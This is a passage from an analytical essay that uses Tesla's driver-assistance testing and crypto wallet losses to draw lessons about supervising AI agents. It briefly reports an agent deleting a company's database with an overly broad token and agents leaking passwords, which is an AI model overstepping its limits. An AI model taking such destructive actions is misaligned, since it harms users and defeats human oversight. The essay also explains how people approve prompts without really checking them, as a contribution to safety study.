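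At its best, the beta program let Tesla find and fix faults quickly. In October 2021 a new version of FSD Beta began giving false collision warnings, and some cars braked for no reason. Tesla returned its testers to the previous version within about a day and soon released a corrected one. It then filed a recall covering 11,704 cars. If every Tesla owner had received the faulty version at once, many more cars would have braked unexpectedly in traffic.

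However, finding a failure did not guarantee a fix. Labelers regularly saw cars speeding, sometimes by 20 to 30 miles per hour, but told Reuters that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority. Four former employees said that managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts. So even when Tesla's own cameras had recorded a failure, the company might not prioritize it until it drew bad publicity, much as Railway changed its deletion rule only after Crane's post spread.

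The fixes also did not always last. Each update improved some behavior and made other behavior worse, and one former employee said the number of miles between takeovers "would go up and down like the stock market". News reports about cars failing to stop at railroad crossings had prompted one of the projects. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a driver using the then-latest version said the car had nearly driven into a train at an active crossing.

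The labelers' accounts probably make the software look worse than it is, because their job was to review clips where something had gone wrong. Reuters did not see the videos. It also reports that FSD can handle many situations, sometimes for long periods.

### Failures that a regulator had to raise

Some problems were fixed only after outside pressure. One setting in FSD Beta let cars roll slowly through all-way stops if they detected nobody nearby. Tesla had designed it that way, presumably because many people drive like that, so no tester would have reported it as a bug. The setting is an example of normalized deviance, since Tesla built a common traffic violation into the software. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update.

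A year later, NHTSA asked Tesla to recall every car with FSD Beta. The software could drive through an intersection late in a yellow light, stop too briefly at a stop sign, react poorly to changes in the speed limit, or go straight ahead from a turn-only lane. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a voluntary recall, which it carried out by software update. It identified 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

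NHTSA had found these faults in its own tests, according to Michigan Public (2023). By then Tesla had more than two years of data from customers. Tesla may have missed the behavior, but its disagreement with NHTSA makes it more likely that the company knew how the cars drove and did not consider it dangerous. Even when testers show a company what its product does, they can't make it agree that the behavior is a defect.

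NHTSA has since opened several more investigations. The latest records show them at these stages:

| Subject | Reports NHTSA had identified | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a parked car remotely | 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, no injuries | Closed in April 2026 without a recall |
| Whether the 2023 Autopilot recall worked | 20 crashes after the fix | Open in May 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | Upgraded in March 2026, a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall |
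| FSD breaking traffic laws | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured | Open in May 2026 |

Tesla's remote driving feature is the strongest case for letting customers find the faults. It moves cars around parking lots at low speed, and its crashes did only minor damage. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that Tesla sent out six software updates, which NHTSA considered adequate. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports no injuries.

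Tesla responded much more slowly to a much worse failure, which involved poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. One of these crashes killed a person in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an improvement the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

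Tesla may not have learned of the crash at once, so the seven-month gap does not prove that the company ignored it, but drivers kept using the same software throughout that time. Tesla calculated that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Despite having video from millions of cars, it had similar difficulty in the investigation of traffic violations such as running red lights. In a request for more time that NHTSA (2026) published, Tesla explained that a keyword search for incidents NHTSA had asked about returned so many unrelated records that 8,313 remained for staff to check by hand.

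NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) reports that several cars drove through red lights at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla then acted to address the problem there. The scope of that fix matters because drivers elsewhere benefited only if Tesla corrected how the software recognizes traffic lights, not just how cars handle that intersection.

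### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

The clearest evidence of harm comes from NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to react to. In 145, the car slid off a slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automatic steering. Drivers had apparently misused the system in at least 13 fatal crashes.

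Those figures exclude FSD Beta, for which NHTSA separately counted 75 crashes, one of them fatal. FSD Beta had far fewer users than Autopilot for most of the period, so its lower crash count does not show that it was safer.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) measures how long drivers had to react. For 109 of the head-on collisions with a vehicle or obstacle, the agency could work out when the hazard would have become visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these collisions, and for ten seconds or more in 19. A car at 70 miles per hour covers more than 150 meters in five seconds. In 135 incidents with braking data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

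These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. At the time, the main check was whether the driver's hands moved the steering wheel slightly, which a person can do while looking at a phone. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks with a system that encouraged drivers to trust it.

Crash records show that requiring drivers to supervise the car does not ensure that they will, even when the car keeps reminding them. The records leave out attentive drivers who brake in time to avoid a crash, so they cannot show how many drivers stop paying attention.

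In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and suspend Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The fix spread quickly because Tesla could install it remotely, and 98.8% of the cars had it by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But part of the fix was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Anthropic's move to auto mode has the same weakness, because people who chose bypass mode can keep it.

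### Harm to people outside the car

Some of the people harmed by drivers' inattention had never agreed to supervise the system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

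In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that such large awards discourage useful innovation.

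The case involved Autopilot rather than FSD Beta, but both raise the same question of responsibility. A company can design software that needs constant supervision, know that some people will not provide it, and point to the warning when somebody dies. The jury put most of the blame on the driver but still held Tesla partly responsible. If the verdict stands, a warning to the user will not fully protect a developer from claims by bystanders, at least in cases like this one.

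Other claims have ended in private settlements. In June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a pedestrian's death involving FSD, and in September it settled one over the death of a driver whose car hit a parked fire truck with Autopilot on, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A settlement can compensate people sooner than a trial, but it keeps the evidence out of open court, where other companies and drivers could learn from it.

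More bystanders died in 2026. A Tesla ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Another crossed a highway median and killed a school board member (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on in both cases. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes from partly redacted federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

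A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The software may also have prevented deaths, which no records would show. To find out, researchers would need to compare crash rates on similar roads with and without it.

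### What happens to drivers' attention

Crash investigators see only the drivers whose supervision failed. Researchers who record ordinary trips can see how attention changes before anything goes wrong.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could control its speed and steer within its lane. At first, these ten were about as attentive with the system on as with it off. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance. Ten drivers is a small sample, but they knew that cameras were recording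 them, which, if anything, should have made them more careful.

Researchers at Virginia Tech compared people who owned partly automated cars with people who borrowed one for a few weeks. Owners were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off, while borrowers were less likely to be distracted with them on. This fits the Massachusetts result and means a short trial with new users can make a system look safer than it will be once they are used to it.

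Owners may have been sensible to some extent, because a little distraction is less dangerous for a driver who uses the system mainly on empty highways than for one in city traffic. But the drivers in the Autopilot crashes NHTSA investigated had relaxed too much, and neither of these studies could show how many others had relaxed as much without crashing.

Reminders to pay attention can teach drivers to respond to the warnings without watching the road more closely. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people who had never used Autopilot drove a Tesla with it for a month. Over about 12,000 miles, they set off 3,858 attention warnings, roughly one every three miles. They soon learned to respond before a warning escalated, usually by nudging the wheel. But around the time of each reminder, they increasingly looked away from the road, took their hands off the wheel or did something else.

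*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023), by Nordhoff and colleagues, draws on interviews with 103 people who had used FSD Beta and Autopilot. Drivers grew complacent with Autopilot, the more dependable system. Some let their minds wander or fell asleep, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to fool the check for hands on the wheel. FSD Beta was less reliable, which kept drivers tense and alert because they had to be ready for it to do something dangerous at any moment. The interviews cannot show how common any of this was.

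If that pattern is general, the most dangerous time comes after the first testers have finished, when the software works well enough that people stop watching it but still needs supervision. Early adopters may then have had few crashes partly because the product was bad enough to keep them watching.

### Crash reports without miles

Before 2021, NHTSA mostly heard about crashes involving automation through complaints, news stories and whatever companies chose to tell it. That year it issued the Standing General Order, which now requires 106 named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. For a Level 2 system, a company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and somebody died or went to a hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user.

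Without the 30-second window, a driver might grab the wheel just before impact and the company could say that a person was driving at the time. An unverified report, such as a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's complaint, is enough to start the time limit for reporting, so a company cannot wait until it has finished its own investigation.

Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update the report on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days. It also ended the requirement to report Level 2 crashes whose only notable result was that the car was towed, according to ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements for vehicles with Level 2 assisted driving* (2025). NHTSA wanted to concentrate on the reports most likely to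 lead to action. But supporters of early release hope to learn from smaller failures, such as a crash that wrecks a car but hurts nobody, before somebody dies.

The order has helped alert NHTSA to possible safety problems. It produced the four crash reports that prompted the poor-visibility investigation, and NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year. The reports do not show which system is safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so the agency cannot calculate crash rates from the reports. A company whose cars transmit data automatically will also report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

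Even Tesla's data have gaps. Its cars mostly notify the company of a crash when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. A severe impact can also destroy the antenna the car needs to send the notification. Tesla regularly asks NHTSA to keep the software version and the description of a crash confidential, so reporters covering fatal crashes often can't tell whether Autopilot or FSD was in use.

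Several groups asked NHTSA to collect more data. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage because it sees the order as an early warning rather than a way to compare companies. It also declined to add reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on industry. The agency can still demand mileage when it investigates a particular company. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. In a June letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators urged the agency to require mileage after all, so that it could check companies' safety claims.

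Tesla executives said that cars using the company's systems were ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag inflated, but had compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are milder. When a former NHTSA statistician counted only airbag crashes for both groups, the advantage fell to about three times.

Even three is too favorable. The average Tesla is about four years old and the average American car almost 13, and newer cars of every brand have features that prevent crashes. People also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose a system is exactly as safe as a human driver everywhere, with 0.2 crashes per million miles on highways and 1 in cities. If people drive half their miles on highways but use the system there for 90% of its miles, the two rates are

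$$0.5(0.2) + 0.5(1) = 0.60 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9(0.2) + 0.1(1) = 0.28.$$

The system would look more than twice as safe even if it prevented no crashes. Tesla still presented its statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands when it sought approval for FSD, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026).

Better comparisons are possible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the type of road, and publishes the results with outside researchers. Agent companies could make similar comparisons between sessions in which people gave agents the same kind of task and the same access.

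### What carries over to agents

The finding most likely to apply to agents is that people learn to satisfy a check without actually supervising. Nudging the steering wheel or clicking "approve" shows that someone is there, but doesn't show that they have looked. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, behaved much like drivers who had learned to silence a reminder. Prompting users more often would probably make them click more before it made them more careful.

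A good record under supervision is also weak evidence of how a system would do alone. Suppose a car makes one mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause a crash, and drivers catch 999 of every 1,000 of these mistakes. The car will crash once in a million miles with a driver, but once every 1,000 miles without one. The same is true of an agent whose user corrects it often, so a developer who wants to remove the permission prompts needs to know how many mistakes users caught as well as how many they missed.

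The biggest difference between cars and AI agents is that an agent can usually pause before a dangerous action, while a car at highway speed can't. A driver may have five seconds to notice a truck and brake. An agent can pause before deleting a database, or the hosting company can delay the deletion, as Railway now does, with little downside beyond the wait. Agent developers can therefore rely less on constant attention than carmakers do, if they know which actions are worth holding back. Knowing this is harder for a message to a stranger, which does its harm as soon as it arrives, and harder still when an attacker is trying to make a dangerous action look routine.

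Carmakers can also learn from failures more easily than agent developers can. A crash leaves wreckage, injured people and often a police report, and NHTSA can demand a company's records and press for a recall. Replit and Railway, by contrast, changed their products because customers complained in public. A driver also usually sees the truck that the software missed. An agent developer who copied Tesla's method and studied only the moments when users took over would miss failures that users do not notice, such as a leaked password.

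## What losses in crypto self-custody taught and cost

People who keep their own cryptocurrency have mostly had no regulator like NHTSA to help them learn from failures. Like someone who gives an agent access to live data, they can do permanent damage by approving a single action. They have lost money this way for more than a decade, often in public, so there is a record of which lessons lasted.

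### Holding your own key

Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger of how much money each address holds. To make a payment, the owner of an address signs it with a private key, a very large secret number. A wallet is the program or device that stores the key and signs with it. The network checks only that the signature is valid, so anyone who learns the key can spend the money, and no bank can reverse the payment. If the owner loses the key, nobody can spend the money.

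Many people leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency and holds the keys for its customers. But exchanges can fail. Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014 after losing about 850,000 bitcoins, most of which belonged to customers. It later found 200,000 of them, but customers waited about ten years for repayments to begin. "Not your keys, not your coins" became the slogan of self-custody, which means holding the keys yourself. Self-custody protects people from a badly run exchange, but it makes each of them responsible for keeping their keys safe.

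Not everyone wants the job of securing their own coins. In *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most*, Roberts (2026) says he loves the idea of self-custody but found it easier to leave his small holdings with a reputable exchange. Krombholz and colleagues surveyed 990 Bitcoin users for *The other side of the coin* (2016). About 46% kept at least some of their coins with a web-hosted service, and about half of those used nothing else.

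### Estimating the losses

Analysts can't observe lost keys, so they infer losses from inactivity. They assume that owners can no longer spend coins that have not moved for many years, with some allowance for long-term savers. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, used this kind of reasoning in 2017 to estimate that between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoins were permanently lost. The range is wide because coins held by a long-term saver look the same on the ledger as coins whose owner threw away the hard drive with the key.

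Inactive coins can also move again. Milk Sad's *Update #13* (2025), by a volunteer research group, describes 227,294 wallets with weak keys. Somebody put small sums into wallets in this set in 2018, and the money sat untouched for years. Between 2023 and 2025 it all moved, probably because thieves had worked out the keys. An analyst in 2022 could easily have counted those coins as lost.

In Krombholz and colleagues' survey, 22% of users had lost money through security breaches or their own mistakes. The true rate could be higher, since people who lost everything may have given up on Bitcoin and never seen the survey. It could also be lower, if people who had lost money were more likely to respond.

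Chainalysis's latest full-year figures, reported in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025), show that thieves broke into personal wallets 158,000 times that year and took $713 million from at least 80,000 people, or about $4,500 per theft. The total stolen was down from $1.5 billion in 2024, but the number of thefts had roughly tripled since 2022, when Chainalysis counted 54,000 thefts and 40,000 victims, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Crime Escalates* (2025).

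As with agent failures, nobody knows the exposure behind these counts. Chainalysis says personal-wallet theft has likely risen in part because more people hold cryptocurrency. It has also developed new ways to detect these thefts, which it calls "by nature underreported".

### Passwords that strangers could guess

Some early users kept their money in a "brain wallet", which turns a password into a private key by a fixed calculation. The owner doesn't have to store the key, because typing the password again recreates it. But a thief can run the same calculation on song lyrics, proverbs and common passwords, work out the matching addresses in advance, and watch the public ledger for deposits to them.

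At a million guesses per second, a thief can try the billion most likely passwords in less than 17 minutes. Vasek and colleagues found that thieves emptied most brain wallets with weak passwords within 24 hours of being created, and more likely within minutes, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of wallet security.

Warnings did not solve this. *A first look at the usability of bitcoin key management* (2018) examined a website for making brain wallets. The site's password box advised users to enter a long, original sentence that appeared in no song or book, but nothing on the site explained what the password was for. Even users who understood the advice risked losing their money by forgetting the sentence, because one strange enough to be safe is also easy to forget.

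Wallet makers eventually took the choice of key away from users. A modern wallet generates the key at random and displays it as a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 words from a fixed list, which the owner writes down. Twelve words give $2^{128}$ possible keys, far too many to search. A newcomer now gets a strong key without knowing about brain wallets. However, the owner has to trust that the key is really random, because they can't tell by looking at a phrase whether a computer could guess it.

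### The Parity freeze

Multi-signature wallets protect against the theft of a single key by requiring several keys to approve a payment. Parity Technologies offered one for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, where a wallet can be a small program that runs on the ledger. Parity's wallets all relied on one shared program, called a library, for most of their functions.

On July 19, 2017, thieves used a flaw in these Parity wallets to steal about $32 million. Parity released a corrected library the next day. Sophos, a security company, explains that the new library still had the features of an ordinary wallet, including a command to destroy itself. It also needed an owner, and nobody had claimed ownership. Only wallets created after the July fix depended on this library, so the next people harmed were those who had received the fix.

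On November 6, a user called devops199 claimed ownership of the library and triggered its self-destruct command. Over 500 wallets holding coins worth more than $150 million stopped working, according to Proskauer's *When smart contracts are outsmarted*. The user reported it on Parity's GitHub page in a post titled *anyone can kill your contract*, writing "I accidentally killed it." *Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017) puts the report 29 minutes after the command. Parity warned the public about four hours later.

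That report came very quickly, but it didn't help anyone whose money was already frozen. Coin Bureau's *Parity issues a Post Mortem on the Kill that Froze Millions* describes an earlier suggestion on GitHub that would have prevented the freeze, but Parity had mistaken it for a convenience. Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports that the company had postponed the change until a regular update. Railway made much the same mistake with its immediate deletions.

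Parity commissioned a security audit, stopped offering multi-signature wallets for a time, and later directed new users to a different design. Getting the money back would have required the people who run Ethereum to agree to change its ledger, as they had done in 2016 to undo a large theft. In 2018, *EIP-999* proposed restoring the library in a form that nobody could claim or destroy. A critic in the discussion replied that many people had lost money through mistakes, and that choosing which ones to rescue would invite bribery. Fortune (2019) reported that Parity's Jutta Steiner was still arguing for a rescue that year, after a change to Ethereum that she said would have prevented the vulnerability.

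The critic had a reasonable point. If a ledger's operators can undo an honest mistake, somebody can also lobby them to reverse a legitimate payment. But the people who bore the losses under that principle had chosen a multi-signature wallet because it was supposed to be safer.

### Milk Sad

In July 2023, a careful owner found a wallet empty. The owner had created its 24-word recovery phrase on a laptop that never went online, and kept it in hardware wallets, which are small devices that sign payments without revealing the key to a computer. A friend with a similar setup had lost money in the same minute. Milk Sad's *Technical write-up* describes how they traced the losses to Libbitcoin Explorer, a free program both had used to create their phrases.

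The program took its randomness from 32 bits of the computer's clock, so it could generate only $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, different keys, however long the phrase was. The investigators set a computer's clock to the same moment twice and got the same 24 words both times, which proved that the phrase depended on the clock. The words began with "milk sad", which gave the flaw its name.

A thief can find every victim in one search of those keys by comparing each candidate with all the addresses on the ledger. Reitter (2023) reports in *Update #1* that an ordinary desktop processor could search all the possible keys for one type of wallet made with the program in about 70 minutes. At that speed, searching $2^{128}$ keys would take about $10^{25}$ years. The group first put the thefts at more than $900,000, and Reitter later traced possible further losses of over $2.5 million.

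The weak code had been in official releases since March 2017. Its developers first replied that they were too busy, then that they did not consider it a bug, because they had warned in their documentation that the command "can introduce cryptographic weakness". But other pages of the documentation used the command without a warning, as did examples one of the developers had contributed to a popular book, *Mastering Bitcoin*. The investigators published their findings 18 days after discovering the flaw, because thieves were already exploiting it and the project had no way to contact its users.

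Trust Wallet, a commercial product, had recently handled nearly the same flaw much better. It corrected its code four days after researchers at the hardware wallet maker Ledger reported the problem, then privately told affected users to move their money. It also repaid victims, who had lost about $170,000, and gave the researchers $100,000. Trust Wallet seems to have done better mostly because the company behind it had money and a list of users.

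Even so, its public warning in April 2023 did not protect users of Libbitcoin Explorer. Ledger's researchers noted that some vulnerable addresses were older than Trust Wallet, so other software probably had the flaw too. The first suspected thefts from Libbitcoin wallets began eight days after the researchers published. The timing may be a coincidence, but a detailed account of one product's flaw can also help thieves find it in others.

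### The same kind of flaw in a trusted device

In 2023, Milk Sad's investigators advised people to protect their recovery phrase with an extra passphrase from a separate source of randomness, to trust only heavily audited software, and to keep a record of how they created each wallet. A larger theft in 2026 tested the advice about passphrases and audits.

On July 29, 2026, thieves began emptying wallets that people had created with Coldcard, a hardware wallet popular with cautious Bitcoin owners. Its Canadian maker, Coinkite, had built a hardware random-number generator into the device, but a software change in March 2021 accidentally connected key creation to a much weaker generator. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reports that some older models had only about 40 bits of randomness instead of 128. By November, thieves had taken about 1,779 bitcoins from more than 8,600 addresses,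 according to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026).

Owners who had followed the advice to use a strong, unique passphrase had a real barrier against the thieves, as did those who had mixed in at least 50 private dice rolls when they created the key. Fifty rolls of a fair die provide $50 \times \log_2 6 \approx 129$ bits of entropy, enough for a safe key even if the device adds no randomness.

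Trusting audited software did not help. At least 15 independent reviews of the public code missed the flaw between 2021 and 2026. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that reviewers had confirmed that the good generator was present, but had not checked that key creation used it. A few weeks before the thefts, the company had also asked one of the best AI models to review its code, and the model found nothing serious. Once the flaw was public, several developers quickly reproduced the attack with help from AI models, which is much easier when you know that a flaw exists and roughly where.

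Owners could infer almost nothing about this danger from five years without a known theft, since nobody seems to have been attacking the keys. Coinkite found the cause within a day of the first public reports and released corrected software the day after. But the new software cannot repair existing keys, so each owner has to create a new key and move the money. Owners who never hear the news remain at risk.

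### What newcomers inherited

Wallet makers have built lessons from earlier losses into their products, and these protections work even for newcomers who don't know why they exist, much as Railway's 48-hour delay does. Few people now make up a password to serve as a private key, and many keep larger sums on a hardware wallet, out of reach of ordinary computer viruses.

Lessons that depend on each person's judgment have spread less well. Phishing persists because a thief who can't extract a key can still ask the owner for it or for a signature. Fortune (2025) describes North Korean hackers who sent emails and text messages with links that gave them access to people's private wallets. Others pose as recruiters and use fake technical interviews to collect passwords.

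A signing request can be hard to understand. A person who wants to trade $50 worth of a token may have to approve a program that moves their tokens, and the approval may let the program move any amount at any later time. For years, many wallets displayed such requests as strings of code. Newer signing screens are designed to state in words what will leave the wallet and who will receive it. They help only if the wallet can interpret the request and the owner reads it, and people who face many similar prompts tend to stop reading.

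In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by altering the web page on which its staff reviewed a routine transfer. The staff used hardware wallets and needed several signatures for each transfer, but the signers approved a different transaction from the one they saw. Requiring more signatures adds little protection if all the signers rely on the same false display.

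Research on users also suggests that products leave newcomers to work out much on their own. Mai, Pfeffer and colleagues interviewed 29 people and found misconceptions about cryptocurrency that endangered their security. They also found that wallets and exchanges did not counter these misconceptions effectively. *Bits Under the Mattress* (2021) sorted 395 users into "cypherpunks", "hodlers" and "rookies", partly so that designers could fit their warnings to each group.

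Experience does not guarantee safety, however. Roberts describes Coldcard's victims as long-time Bitcoin owners who understood the technology and followed the standard advice. They lost money through a fault they had no practical way to see, rather than through the mistakes that beginners tend to make and experts know how to avoid.

The number of thefts from personal wallets has still risen, so newcomers have not inherited enough of the lessons from earlier losses. It is harder to tell whether they are repeating those losses at the same rate, because there are more of them, thieves have improved, and Chainalysis suggests that better security at large services has pushed thieves toward individuals.

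### Learning without anyone in charge

The public ledger helps victims find the cause of a loss. Milk Sad's first two victims could see that the thief's transactions had also drained hundreds of other addresses, perhaps belonging to as many as a thousand people, so they knew to look for a common cause. They could then test their theory that weak keys were to blame by generating such keys and checking whether the matching addresses had ever held money. They found more than 2,600 such addresses, including their own.

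The ledger records that money moved, but not why. Milk Sad's researchers point out that they usually can't call a transfer theft until the owner does. In December 2020, somebody took a fortune in bitcoin from LuBian, a Chinese mining operation. All the transfers were public from the day they happened. The theft still went unreported until August 2025, according to *Intelligence agents uncover unreported 2020 Bitcoin theft from Chinese mining pool LuBian* (Ali, 2025). In 2026, lawyers were still arguing about who was responsible, as Bloomberg Government's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* describes.

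The ledger also has no contact details, so the Milk Sad group considered passing warnings through exchanges that had dealt with the affected addresses. They decided against moving people's money to safety themselves, partly because they could not have reliably returned it. An owner normally proves ownership by signing a message with the key, but here any thief could calculate the same key and sign too. The group ran a service where people could check their own phrases, but closed it later that year.

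Volunteers and companies have built other ways, besides the ledger, to share information about thefts, scams and software flaws. SEAL 911 is a free emergency line on the messaging app Telegram, where victims can reach vetted security experts while a theft is in progress. Public databases such as Chainabuse collect reports of addresses and websites that scammers use, and some wallets warn users before they connect to a known phishing site. Bitcoin Optech's *Responsible disclosures* indexes software flaws by year. Web3 Is Going Just Great is a running public log of crypto failures and has an entry for Milk Sad.

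INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), the entry for Milk Sad in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, tells users to move their money. It also records that the developers consider their warnings sufficient and that others disagree. People could therefore learn of the danger from a shared record even though the software's developers denied that it was a bug.

Rivals sometimes help each other too. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet*, Ledger's researchers reported a weakness in January 2026 in a security chip that its competitor Trezor uses, before anyone had lost money. The chip's maker had commissioned the test. Trust Wallet also rewarded Ledger's researchers for finding its flaw. So companies can get competitors to share what they find by inviting and paying for the work.

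After the 2026 thefts, Coinkite published a list of all known security research on its products and urged other wallet makers to check their code. It also asked customers to warn anyone they knew who might be affected. The request is sensible, but it means some owners will learn their savings are at risk only if a friend remembers which device they bought.

### "Your keys, your fault"

Self-custody makes owners responsible for their own funds, and people can easily come to think that anyone who loses money deserved to. Crypto News Australia's *Disappearance of $900K Puts Focus on Vintage Bitcoin Project Libbitcoin* reports that Libbitcoin's lead developer, Eric Voskuil, responded to the Milk Sad report by blaming "reckless wallet development". Roberts notes that people usually react to news of a crypto theft with indifference, and that the Coldcard case drew more concern because its victims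 had been careful. By that standard, someone who admits clicking a bad link can expect little sympathy.

Reporting can also bring suspicion. When devops199 explained that they were new to Ethereum and just learning, not everyone believed that the Parity freeze had been an accident. Users who saw that reaction have good reason to stay silent if they break something and fear a lawsuit, even though devops199's prompt report was very useful.

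Shame is hard to separate from the other reasons victims stay silent. Reporting a theft rarely recovers the money and can attract criminals. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) describes kidnappings and home invasions by thieves who force owners to transfer their coins. One Milk Sad victim wrote on Reddit that they had lost about 0.25 bitcoin and saved more than 1.05. The post helped investigators confirm the cause, but strangers could also learn from it that the writer still had about $30,000 that was easy to steal.

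Many victims of the Coldcard thefts may have stayed quiet. By November 18, Coinkite had linked reports of losses to 242 accounts, compared with more than 8,600 robbed addresses. One person can have many addresses, so these figures don't give a reporting rate. An average of ten robbed addresses per victim would mean there were about 860 victims and 28% of them reported, while an average of two would mean only about 6% did. Coinkite thinks the true number of victims is probably higher than 242.

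Victims are more likely to come forward when doing so benefits them. Trust Wallet's repayments gave them a direct reason to, and the Milk Sad group went to the FBI partly so that victims could document their losses for taxes. Neither approach requires first deciding whether the victim was careless.

### Which lessons apply to agents

Agents can also take actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending a private file to a stranger. Many of their other actions are easier to contain than a Bitcoin payment, because a company often runs the system that receives the command. Railway could recover PocketOS's data and add a delay to later deletions, while Parity could only ask the thousands of people running the network to change its ledger.

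Overly broad permissions create almost exactly the same problem for AI agents as for crypto wallets. The token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database was meant for a narrow purpose but allowed far more, like an approval for a $50 trade that covers everything in the wallet. In both cases, a good default would limit the permission to the amount or task at hand and let it expire. Leaked secrets are also a shared problem. If an agent exposes a password, the user has to change it, because updating the agent doesn't make the password safe, just as new software didn't make an old Coldcard key safe.

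Agents' mistakes, unlike crypto thefts, have no public record that includes every loss. Milk Sad's victims could see within days that many others had lost money in the same minute, while Crane could see only his own company's deletion. The evidence of an agent's mistake is usually in a log on the user's computer or with the company that runs the model, so outside researchers can't count similar cases or check a theory against all of them. Thieves also have a financial reason to look for weak wallets, which eventually exposes the flaw, but no one has a similar reason to look for mistakes such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

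A public ledger like crypto's would not work for AI agents, because a log of an agent's session may contain private emails, customer records and passwords. People who want to share agent failures have to remove much of that first, and they may remove details an engineer needs to find the cause.

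## Where an agent failure can be reported, and what happens to the report

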